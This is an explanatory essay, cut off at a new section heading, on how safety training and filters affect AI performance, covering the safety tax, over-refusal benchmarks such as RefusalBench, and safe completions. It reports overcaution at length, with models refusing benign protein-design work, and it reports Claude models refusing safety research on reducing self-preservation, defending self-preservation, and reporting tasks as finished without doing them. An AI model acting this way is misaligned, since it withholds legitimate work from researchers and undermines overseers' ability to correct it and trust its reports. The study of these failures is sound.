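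Comparing the losses on the two kinds of work is even harder than measuring one of them. To find out whether hard-to-verify work loses 3 points more than checkable work, researchers have to subtract one measured drop from the other, and the result contains the random errors of both. They need twice as many trials in each condition and have four conditions instead of two, for a total of about 35,000 trials.

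Pairing reduces the number of runs needed. If the model does the same tasks with and without the restriction, easy tasks mostly succeed both times and hard ones mostly fail both times, so only the tasks whose outcome changes add noise. Suppose the restriction turns 6.5% of tasks from success to failure, and another 3.5% change from failure to success by chance. The drop is still 3 points, but detecting it takes about 870 tasks run twice each, or 1,740 runs instead of 8,800. Measuring the asymmetry then takes about 7,000 runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences when comparing models. Open-ended work probably benefits less from pairing, because an inconsistent judge will change some verdicts even when the quality stays the same.

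A tempting shortcut is to run a few tasks many times. One hundred tasks with 44 attempts each also make 4,400 trials, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With $k$ tasks, $m$ attempts at each and a correlation $\rho$ between attempts at the same task, the equivalent number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho=0.5$, the 4,400 trials are equivalent to 196 independent ones, and more attempts at the same tasks would never raise that number above 200. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, groups repeated attempts by task because treating them as independent understates the error.

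DRACO's published margins are easy to misread. The leading system scores 70.5 ± 0.3, but the 0.3 is the spread over five gradings of the same 100 tasks. If scores typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the score would have a standard error of about 2 points as an estimate for research requests in general. Repeated gradings average out chance variation within each task. But if a filter flags the word "exploit" and three of the tasks contain it, the filter will flag those three every time, and the repeats won't show how common such tasks are in real work.

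### When the measured loss is zero

If a team runs all these trials and finds no loss on open-ended work, the restriction may be harmless, or the judge may have missed the harm. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven model judges with two kinds of edits, some that should change a verdict and some that shouldn't. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but responded to only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1%. If a restriction spoiled 10 reports in 100, an average judge from this group would react to about 3 of them and wrongly react to about 5 of the other 90.

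Human graders can also make a difference look smaller than it is. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared pairs of AI-written research reports agreed with each other 58% of the time. We'd expect that rate if one report in each pair is really better and each expert independently picks it 70% of the time, since $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Suppose the unrestricted model's report is better in 57.5% of pairs. Graders like these would prefer it in $0.575\times0.7+0.425\times0.3=53\%$ of pairs. Its lead over an even split would shrink from 7.5 points to 3, and the team would need about six times as many comparisons to detect it.

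None of this is evidence that a large loss exists. If these graders report a lead of zero, give or take 3 points, the real lead could be anywhere between −7.5 and 7.5. That result is equally consistent with a moderate loss, no loss, and a small benefit. Someone who believes that restrictions do great damage to research in ways no benchmark detects needs some other reason for that belief.

Researchers can test how sensitive a measure is by deliberately making some reports worse, for instance by deleting a key piece of evidence, and checking whether the scores fall. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing model judges, makes such changes systematically, but a judge that passes this test may still be applying the wrong standard.

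Comparisons between models give a rough idea of how well a preference test could detect fallback to a weaker model. In an Anthropic test of financial analysis, a model judge preferred Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8's in 74% of comparisons, so the test could easily detect fallback to Opus 4.8 on every task. If only one task in 20 fell back, the restricted model would win 48.8% of comparisons with the unrestricted one. Confirming that it was 1.2 points short of an even split would take about 13,600 independent comparisons, and Anthropic's test had 2,491, spread over several pairs of models. On GDPval-AA, where Fable 5's win rate over Opus 4.8 was 56%, the same rate of fallback would produce a deficit of 0.3 points.

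## What safety training does to test scores and to open-ended work

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it can affect every answer, even to requests that no filter would flag. A model trained to decline questions about bombs may also become slightly worse at repairing scripts or judging outlines. Researchers have looked for this side effect since at least 2021, mostly with mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests.

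### How refusal lessons spread

At each step of refusal training, the developer slightly adjusts the model's weights to make a refusal more likely. The model uses many of the same weights for algebra, so the adjustments also make it better or worse at algebra.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, worked out when it gets worse. Let $s$ be the direction in which a small change to the weights improves safety fastest, and $r$ the same for reasoning. After a step of size $\eta$ along $s$, reasoning performance changes by approximately

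$$\eta\,(s\cdot r)$$

If the two directions partly oppose each other, $s\cdot r$ is negative and reasoning suffers. In a model with only two weights, suppose $s=(3,-1)$ and $r=(0,2)$. Then $s\cdot r=-2$, and a step of 0.01 lowers reasoning performance by 0.02. The remedy is to remove the part of the safety step that opposes $r$:

$$s'=s-\frac{s\cdot r}{|r|^2}\,r=(3,0)$$

The corrected step still improves safety and leaves reasoning unchanged, apart from smaller effects that grow with the square of the step size.

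This method protects only the abilities used to compute $r$. Sun and colleagues computed $r$ from mathematics, code and general questions with reference answers, because computing it requires a score. A developer who can't score research judgment can't protect it this way, which is a reason to expect such methods to reduce performance more on hard-to-verify work than on checkable work.

Developers also train models on preferences. People or models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the reward that the preferences imply, the ideal result of this training is

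$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\rho(y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a poem in any of three ways, and raters slightly prefer one of them, so that $\rho/\beta$ is 1 for that opening and 0 for the others. Its probability rises from 33% to 58%, and to 79% if the training is twice as strong. On an arithmetic problem this concentration helps, provided the preferred answer is the correct one. The poems become more alike, although nobody asked for that.

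### Losses on checkable tests

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described the concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones, and called the difference a tax. As a mild intervention, they put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request. On two Python coding tests, this made small models worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters.

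A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that actual preference training made GPT-3 worse on checkable tests of reading comprehension, completing everyday descriptions and translating French, though mixing in updates on ordinary text greatly reduced these losses. Human raters preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's 85% of the time on customer requests, which were mostly for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Most of this improvement probably came from learning to follow instructions, which the original GPT-3 did badly.

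The largest losses come from a study that trained on refusals alone. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. In one version every refusal followed the same short piece of reasoning, and in the other the model saw long reasoning specific to each question. All the figures are percentages:

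| s1.1-32B | AIME24 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After short, fixed refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The safety tax $T$, measured on the average score, is 49% for the short refusals and 11% for the reasoned ones. With the short refusals, the model scored below the ordinary chat model its developers had built it from, which averaged 40.8. The training took ten minutes on eight processors.

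The short refusals may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, which would hurt most on problems that need long reasoning. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and ability. Huang and colleagues instead suggest that safety examples do less damage when they resemble text the model has already learned from. They also tested DeepSeek32B, which is related to the model that wrote the reasoned refusals. It lost only 1 point on GPQA, but it also became only modestly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

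Safety training can lower a model's test scores without making it safer. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on reasoned refusals, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The safety tax isn't inevitable, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses that word in its definition. Sun and colleagues combined their corrected step with rewards for safe reasoning and continued practice on reasoning problems. The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose slightly for models of 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and fell slightly for one of 7 billion. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

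Safety training can also begin before chat training. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text, about 1% of which was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. On questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After the same chat training, models trained with the documents averaged 0.45 to 0.47 on seven capability tests, depending on when the documents appeared in training, compared with 0.49 for models trained without them.

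Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. In relative terms it is 4% to 8% on average, but scores on some tests changed more. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the model that saw the documents throughout its training scored 55%, compared with 66% for the model without them and 50% for guessing. Two of the three versions trained with the documents did slightly better at arithmetic than the model without them. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

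### When conversation improves and arithmetic gets worse

The capability tests in these refusal and pretraining experiments have known answers, so they don't measure how the same training would affect judgments about research. For more general preference training, we can compare the effects on test scores with the effects on open-ended conversation.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, added a small trainable layer to the Qwen2.5-7B model and trained that layer on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. A setting, $\lambda$, controls how strongly the layer influences the model. At 0 the model behaves as it did before this training, at 1 it behaves as trained, and at 2 it exaggerates the effect of the training.

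| Qwen2.5-7B | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 82.2 | 72.7 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) | 56.4 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate on difficult requests) | 8.3 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| MT-Bench, first question (out of 10) | 7.4 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question (out of 10) | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

Arena-Hard is a poor stand-in for hard-to-verify work here, although using it that way, with GSM8K for checkable work, would make the asymmetry hugely negative. The training made preferred answers more likely, and Arena-Hard then measured how often another language model preferred the answers, which is close to testing the model on what it had just practised. The original model was also weak at conversation, so it had a lot of room to improve.

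Scores fell on the follow-up questions, which are also open-ended. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contained only single questions and answers. Most of the drop disappeared when they gave the model extra training on longer conversations before the preference training. The lack of longer conversations in the preference data therefore seems to have mattered more than whether anyone could check the answers.

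The loss in arithmetic also depended on the model. With the same procedure, Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score rose from 57.0 to 60.7 at $\lambda=1$ but fell to 54.7 at $\lambda=2$.

### Withheld and erased ability

A lower score can mean that training has damaged an ability the model needs for the task, or that the model could still do the task but doesn't.

One of Zhu's test conversations looks like the second case. The tuned model solved a puzzle about which executive parks which car in which space. When it was then asked to list the car colours from last to first, it gave a general ranking of popular car colours that began with black, although the puzzle has no black car. When the experimenters repeated the request with the words "according to the above passage", the model put the five cars in the correct order.

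Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, looked for withheld ability more systematically. They gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with 1.53 million human responses. On a question with a scale from $y_{\min}$ to $y_{\max}$, a model's accuracy is

$$1-\frac{|\hat y-y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

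where $\hat y$ is its answer and $y_{\text{human}}$ the average human response in that country. If people average 3.4 on a four-point scale and the model answers 2.5, it scores $1-0.9/3=0.7$.

A refusal gives no answer $\hat y$, but before a model writes its first word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write. Zahraei and colleagues used the probabilities of only the valid answers (such as 1, 2, 3 and 4) to calculate a probability-weighted average answer. On 29 questions about topics that safety training often targets, such as acceptance of homosexuality, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly to questions from the same group. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 alignment-trained models.

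OLMo-32B's developers published the model at several stages of training. Between the first stage of chat training and the last, its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then to 35.7%. The accuracy of the answers it still gave went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then to 0.667. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training works like a filter on the output and doesn't damage what the model knows.

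If a refusal counts as zero, OLMo's usefulness on these questions is the share it answered times its accuracy on those answers. By this measure, its usefulness still fell from $0.907\times0.599=0.543$ to $0.643\times0.667=0.429$, a safety tax of 21%. A test that scores only the questions a model answers would show an improvement over the same period.

The strongest evidence that the ability survives safety training comes from intervening in the models. Zahraei and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal. Adjusting its strength let them move the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and when they removed it, the model gave the answer it had refused to give. Asking the model how an average person from a country would respond also produced some of these answers, without access to its internals.

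The comparison of hidden and open answers is weaker, because the models answered some questions more readily than others. If public opinion was easier to predict on the questions they refused, the hidden answers would look better for that reason alone. The hidden answers' average advantage also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. On 9 of the original 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily and got the public's views wrong, so there was no hidden answer to release.

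The method could in principle work on the three research outlines, because a model that refused to choose would still assign a probability to each choice. But the experimenters would need to know which outline was best.

### Variety and originality

Preference training concentrates probability on the answers that raters like, which should matter most where a good response has to be unexpected. West and Potts (2025) tested this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* by comparing the base versions of Llama 3.1, trained only to predict text, with four tuned versions of each.

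When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favored 7, while the base models chose much more evenly. When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the tuned models most often repeated none of them, although a truly random sequence usually contains about three repeats. The models also played a hiding game against an opponent that could see their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A player that hides at random would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%, and Meta's own tuned version won 31%.

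In a small contest judged by people, the base models wrote the most original poems, while the tuned models' poems were more pleasant. Originality is hard to verify, but the tuned models also did worse than the base models at the number and hiding games, which a computer can score exactly. All of these tasks reward unpredictability, so the poetry result isn't good evidence that tuning does more harm to hard-to-verify work in general. Some hard-to-verify work, such as choosing the best of three outlines, doesn't call for an unpredictable answer, though thinking of a fourth outline might.

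Researchers also disagree about how uniform current models' output is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, their answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined those metaphors in several ways and found no collapse into two clusters. They also objected that the original test was too easy to pass, because it compared the similarity of answers to one request with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

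Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of the responses. The model can therefore still produce at least part of the missing variety, and a researcher who wants ten different project ideas may get more of it by asking differently.

### How much of this is safety training

These effects can't all be attributed to safety training. The tuned models in West and Potts' tests had also learned to follow instructions, hold conversations and please raters, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the safety examples from that of the other training.

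Those examples may be a small part of the training data. The chat training that Tice and colleagues borrowed from the developers of OLMo 3 contained 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations, or 7%. Its second, preference-based stage had 26,000 among 270,000 pairs, or about 10%. A small share can still have a large effect, as the 1,000 refusals did on s1.1-32B. But if a tuned model writes blander poems, the other 90% or more of its training is at least as plausible a cause. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model twice, with and without the safety examples, and comparing the poems.

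The same caution applies to Qwen2.5-7B's falling arithmetic scores, because its preference data rewarded helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. The refusals in *The Alignment Veto* are easier to attribute to safety training, because they were more common on the topics that such training targets. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones.

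### Both kinds of work under one safety intervention

Sun and colleagues come closest to measuring the asymmetry directly. They tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after safety training on the five checkable tests, and also on two sets of professional tasks that graders score with rubrics, GDPval and ProfBench. They did this for their own method and for STAR-1, which fine-tunes the model on a curated set of safety reasoning. The safety tax $T$ is in brackets:

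| Test | Before | After STAR-1 | After Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding and knowledge | 65.50 | 61.46 (6.2%) | 64.82 (1.0%) |
| GDPval | 49.79 | 49.60 (0.4%) | 49.64 (0.3%) |
| ProfBench | 16.03 | 15.05 (6.1%) | 15.65 (2.4%) |

With STAR-1, the asymmetry is about −6 percentage points if we use GDPval to represent hard-to-verify work and zero if we use ProfBench. With the newer method, it is −0.7 with GDPval and +1.3 with ProfBench. We'd expect a positive figure if the method preserves performance only on work it can score, but the +1.3 depends on a drop of 0.38 points on ProfBench.

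Differences this small could easily be noise. AIME24 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer would raise the average of the five checkable tests by 0.67 points, almost exactly the loss under the newer method. Results also vary across the checkable tests. The model solved 56 of the 166 programming problems in LiveCodeBench, down from 66, a 15% drop, but it improved slightly on HumanEval, another coding test. The two coding results differ more from each other than the checkable average does from either rubric score.

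It is also unclear how much judgment the rubrics measured. The model scored nearly 50 on GDPval both before and after training, but only 16 on ProfBench. If a fluent but shallow answer earns many of GDPval's points, useless work scores far above zero, and $T$ will look small whatever the training did. Neither test requires the model to choose a research direction.

Sun and colleagues also gave the model harmless requests that look dangerous. It refused fewer than 5% of them before safety training and 35% after training with STAR-1. A version trained with their own method refused 48%. Its safety scores match those of the model that kept nearly all its mathematics and coding ability. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced refusals from 48% to 22%. For someone whose legitimate work resembles these requests, the refusals would be a far greater loss than the 1% drop on the checkable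 tests.

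## Refusals of legitimate research requests

To measure over-refusal, researchers send a model harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many it refuses. The result depends on which requests they pick and what they count as a refusal.

### How researchers count refusals

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such requests by hand for *XSTest*, including questions about how to gut a fish and where to buy a can of coke. They added 200 dangerous requests with similar wording, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Three of the researchers sorted the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Any direct attempt at an answer, even a wrong one, counted as compliance, while a response that only suggested alternatives counted as a full refusal.

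Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partially refused another 22% when used with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation). Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused another 16%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were overly sensitive to certain words.

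Newer models soon answered nearly all 250 requests, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. A model with few restrictions wrote forbidden requests and turned each into five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 requests, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused a larger share of dangerous requests mostly refused a larger share of harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89).

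Cui and colleagues chose the requests in the hard set because models had refused them, so a refusal rate on that set doesn't measure how often people run into refusals in ordinary use. They note that models refuse very few ordinary requests in random samples.

Recent models rarely refuse general requests on sensitive subjects. In June 2026, Anthropic tested its models on benign requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API (the interface that other software uses) and without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them, Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% and Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40%. If Fable 5's filters redirect a request to a weaker model and that model answers it, the request presumably doesn't count as refused. On benign questions about suicide and self-harm, the part of this test closest to medicine, Fable 5 refused none through the API and 0.45% in Anthropic's consumer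 app.

### Protein design

Specialists can have a very different experience. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 protein-design prompts in 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple ask for essentially the same work on proteins of increasing biological risk. In one triple, the model has to plan the design of a binder, a protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target. The target is a human receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. ("Dual-use" describes work that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends.)

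In May 2026 they gave each prompt five times to each of 19 models, with a system prompt that only asked for complete answers from a helpful computational biology assistant. Three other models classified most of the responses. The overall rate of strict refusal, which leaves out answers that help partially, ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models, with refusal rates in percent:

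| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 74.6 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 0.13 |
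| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

Sonnet 4.6, which was in both tests, refused 0.40% of Anthropic's benign requests and 32.3% of the benign protein prompts, a rate about 80 times as high. The two figures are compatible because a high refusal rate in a small group barely changes a broad average. If one request in 200 came from a protein designer and Sonnet refused 32.3% of them, those refusals would add only 0.16 percentage points to the overall rate.

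Weidener and colleagues suspect that a filter outside the model, rather than refusal training, produces many of the Claude refusals, because rewording the system prompt had little effect on them. On a subset of 36 prompts, Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% under every wording they tried. Amazon's Nova Pro refused none under most wordings, but 87% when the system prompt told it to decline anything doubtful. The figures in the table therefore describe the service a researcher gets, with training and filters combined.

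Explaining who the user was didn't reduce refusals either. When the system prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work, Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on the 12 benign prompts in that subset rose from 42% to 62%.

### Refusing often and refusing the right things

The last column of the table is Youden's $J$, a measure from diagnostic medicine of how well a test tells two groups apart. Here it is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones:

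$$J=R_{\text{dual-use}}-R_{\text{benign}}$$

Suppose two models each receive 100 benign and 100 dual-use prompts. The first refuses 90 of the benign prompts and 95 of the dual-use ones, so its overall refusal rate is 92.5% and its $J$ is 0.05. The second refuses 5 of the benign prompts and 80 of the dual-use ones, so its overall rate is 42.5% and its $J$ is 0.75. The first model barely distinguishes between the two kinds of request, but someone ranking the models by refusal rate would call it much safer. $J$ is 0 for a model that refuses everything and also for one that refuses nothing.

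Kimi K2.6 is close to the first model in this example and Grok 4.20 to the second. The refusal rate can also be misleading when a developer updates a model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts and all of the dual-use ones. Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 prompts, 21 of them benign, so the overall refusal rate rose from 75% to 91% while $J$ fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

However, $J$ counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is questionable because those prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a binder for a bacterial toxin might help treat people exposed to it. A model with a perfect $J$ of 1 would be useless to a researcher working on such a treatment.

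Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that ask for help making something more harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, compared with 17% of the dual-use prompts. Calculating $J$ from the harmful prompts instead raises Gemini's score from 0.13 to 0.92, so its score in the table may be low partly because it helps with legitimate work. GPT-5.4 Mini does worse on this measure because it refused only 11% of the harmful prompts, compared with 42% of the dual-use ones.

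Defensive computer security has the same problem, since defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software. Anthropic deliberately blocks dual-use security work on Fable 5, including work with defensive applications. It recommends using Opus 4.8 for this work, through a programme that verifies users.

### Scripting compared with protocols and binders

RefusalBench allows a limited test of the asymmetry, because its prompts fall into eight categories of work. One is bioinformatics scripting, which produces code that a researcher can run. Protocol design and binder design produce plans for work whose real test is in a laboratory, so they take longer to judge. These are the refusal rates for the four Claude models together, with 95% confidence intervals where Weidener and colleagues give them:

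| Category | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | 27.0% (19.3–36.4) | 35.0% (26.4–44.7) | 100% |
| Protocol design | 25.0% (17.5–34.3) | 100% | 100% |
| Binder design | 33.9% (27.4–41.1) | 100% | 100% |

If a refusal has no value and the restrictions leave the other answers unchanged, the safety tax equals the refusal rate. The asymmetry on benign targets is then −2 percentage points if protocols represent hard-to-verify work, and +7 if binders do. It is +65 points on borderline targets either way, and zero on dual-use targets.

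The benign differences could easily be chance. The scripting and protocol figures are each based on 100 responses per tier, but only five prompts. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 100 are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. The 65-point difference is too large to explain this way.

Checkability may still have nothing to do with the difference in refusals. The scripts are easier to check than the designs, but they are also further from causing harm, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Weidener and colleagues included scripting as a control, expecting almost no refusals. Before the test, they also ranked the categories by how directly someone could use the output, and scripting came second from the bottom. On benign targets, Claude's refusal rates followed this ranking closely, from 10% for predicting protein structures to 100% for making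 proteins more stable.

The results for structure prediction cast some doubt on both explanations. Structure prediction came last in the ranking, and a researcher can check a predicted structure against a measured one if one exists. Yet the Claude models refused all the borderline structure prompts, as they refused the protocols and binders. Weidener and colleagues can't tell whether Anthropic exempted scripting on purpose or overlooked it.

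Other developers' models show the opposite pattern. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the scripting prompts across all three tiers and roughly 62% of the others, so its asymmetry is strongly negative. DeepSeek R1's few refusals were also concentrated in scripting. However, that result seems to depend on counting empty and cut-off answers as refusals, and long scripts may be more likely to get cut off.

How easily work can be checked probably has little direct effect on whether an AI refuses to help with it. A model or filter decides whether to refuse based on the text of the request, and sometimes of the answer. That text contains the subject, the type of task and the stated purpose, but usually little information about how easily someone could check the result. If refusals hinder hard-to-verify work more, that would be because the subjects and tasks they affect most happen to be hard to verify.

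### One refusal in a chain of steps

Protein designers increasingly use language models to run a sequence of tools. The model might predict a target's structure, generate the backbone of a new protein, choose its amino acids and test the design in a simulation. Each step needs the output of the one before, so a single refusal can stop the project even if the model would have done every other step well.

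If the model refuses step $i$ with probability $q_i$ and the refusals are independent, the chance of getting through all $n$ steps is

$$(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n)$$

On benign targets, the Claude models together refused 10.1% of the prompts for structure prediction, 39.2% of those for designing new proteins and 48.3% of those for choosing sequences. If refusals at each step were independent, a three-step pipeline would finish $0.899\times0.608\times0.517=28\%$ of the time. But refusals probably cluster on certain proteins. If the same targets triggered the refusals at every step, 52% of runs would finish, which is the rate for the worst step alone. In an earlier test of agents using protein-design tools, which Weidener and colleagues cite, three of the six models refused every task.

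As with false alarms from a monitor, the loss from refusals depends more on the number of steps than on how easily the work can be checked. An outright refusal is also easier to notice than a weakened judgment, and the researcher can then rephrase the request, do that step by hand or give it to another model. Weidener and colleagues suggest building pipelines that send each step to a suitable model, although such pipelines could also bypass justified refusals.

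### AI safety research

AI safety researchers often study deception, sabotage and ways to change a model's behaviour, so their requests can look like attempts to misuse or corrupt a model. Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, varied the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research would alter the model itself. Refusals depended mostly on the purpose. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused far more often when the research aimed to reduce a model's self-preservation or whistleblowing than when the aim was to improve its mathematics. GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused much less.

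When the two models refused, they sometimes objected to the goal and argued that self-preservation can be legitimate. At other times they objected to taking part in their own training, or to making changes of that scale without human approval. The refusal rates are weak evidence about ordinary safety research, because Souly and colleagues chose the purposes after seeing how earlier versions of the models behaved.

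The institute's staff also met refusals on two of their own tasks. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format some text, a task that is easy to check, because the text described the test scenarios and the research involved deception. In the second case, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help only after the researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 refused even then.

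When the models worked alone, a refusal could be less obvious, because both often used the tool for reporting a finished task without attempting the task. In some runs, the model started to comply after two or three automatic reminders, once it reconsidered whether the task was harmful.

Later models refuse less of this work. In results Anthropic published in June 2026, the institute found no full refusals of safety research by Claude Mythos 5. The model partially refused in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% for Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own test uses single requests for help with code for safety research. On that test, Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any Claude model so far, and Fable 5's was slightly higher. Only selected partners can use Mythos 5, so the Fable 5 result matters more to most researchers. Anthropic's test covers only coding,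 and a model that readily writes code for safety research might still decline to judge which safety project deserves funding.

### Partial help instead of refusal

A developer can also train a model to give as much of an answer as is safe. OpenAI calls this method safe completion and used it for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe three kinds of response. The model answers fully if the request is harmless, gives general guidance without working details if the subject is restricted, and otherwise declines with a reason and some alternatives. During training, each response earns a reward of

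$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has $h=1$ and $s=0$, a bare refusal has $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a general answer has $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on refusals and one on safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some harmless ones that resembled the rest, an automatic grader scored the two models equally safe and the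 safe-completion model about half a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4.

Legitimate researchers may gain less than these averages. On a broader set of about 9,000 prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point for malicious requests, which the refusal model had often flatly refused, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. The measured gain also depends on what counts as help. XSTest counts a response that only offers alternatives as a full refusal, but Yuan and colleagues give it up to 3 points out of 4.

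Partial help could harm checkable work more than hard-to-verify work. When a user asked GPT-5 for the currents and resistances needed to ignite a firework charge from a distance, it withheld the numbers and offered a checklist of questions for the manufacturer. A script won't run without its key parameters, but advice on which of three outlines to pursue contains few such details, so the model could still give most of it. However, users can see when numbers are missing but may not notice when advice leaves out a consideration. Yuan and colleagues didn't separate their results by how easily someone could check the answers, so we don't know which effect is larger.

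Not all developers think partial answers should replace refusals. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change whether a model refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal.

Safe-completion training also hasn't ended refusals in specialist biology. GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, refused 58% of RefusalBench's benign prompts and gave partial help on only 7% of the dual-use ones, compared with 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weidener and colleagues haven't yet analysed what those partial answers contain. They could range from a full procedure with a warning to advice about a different, harmless problem.

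## The same model with and without safety classifiers

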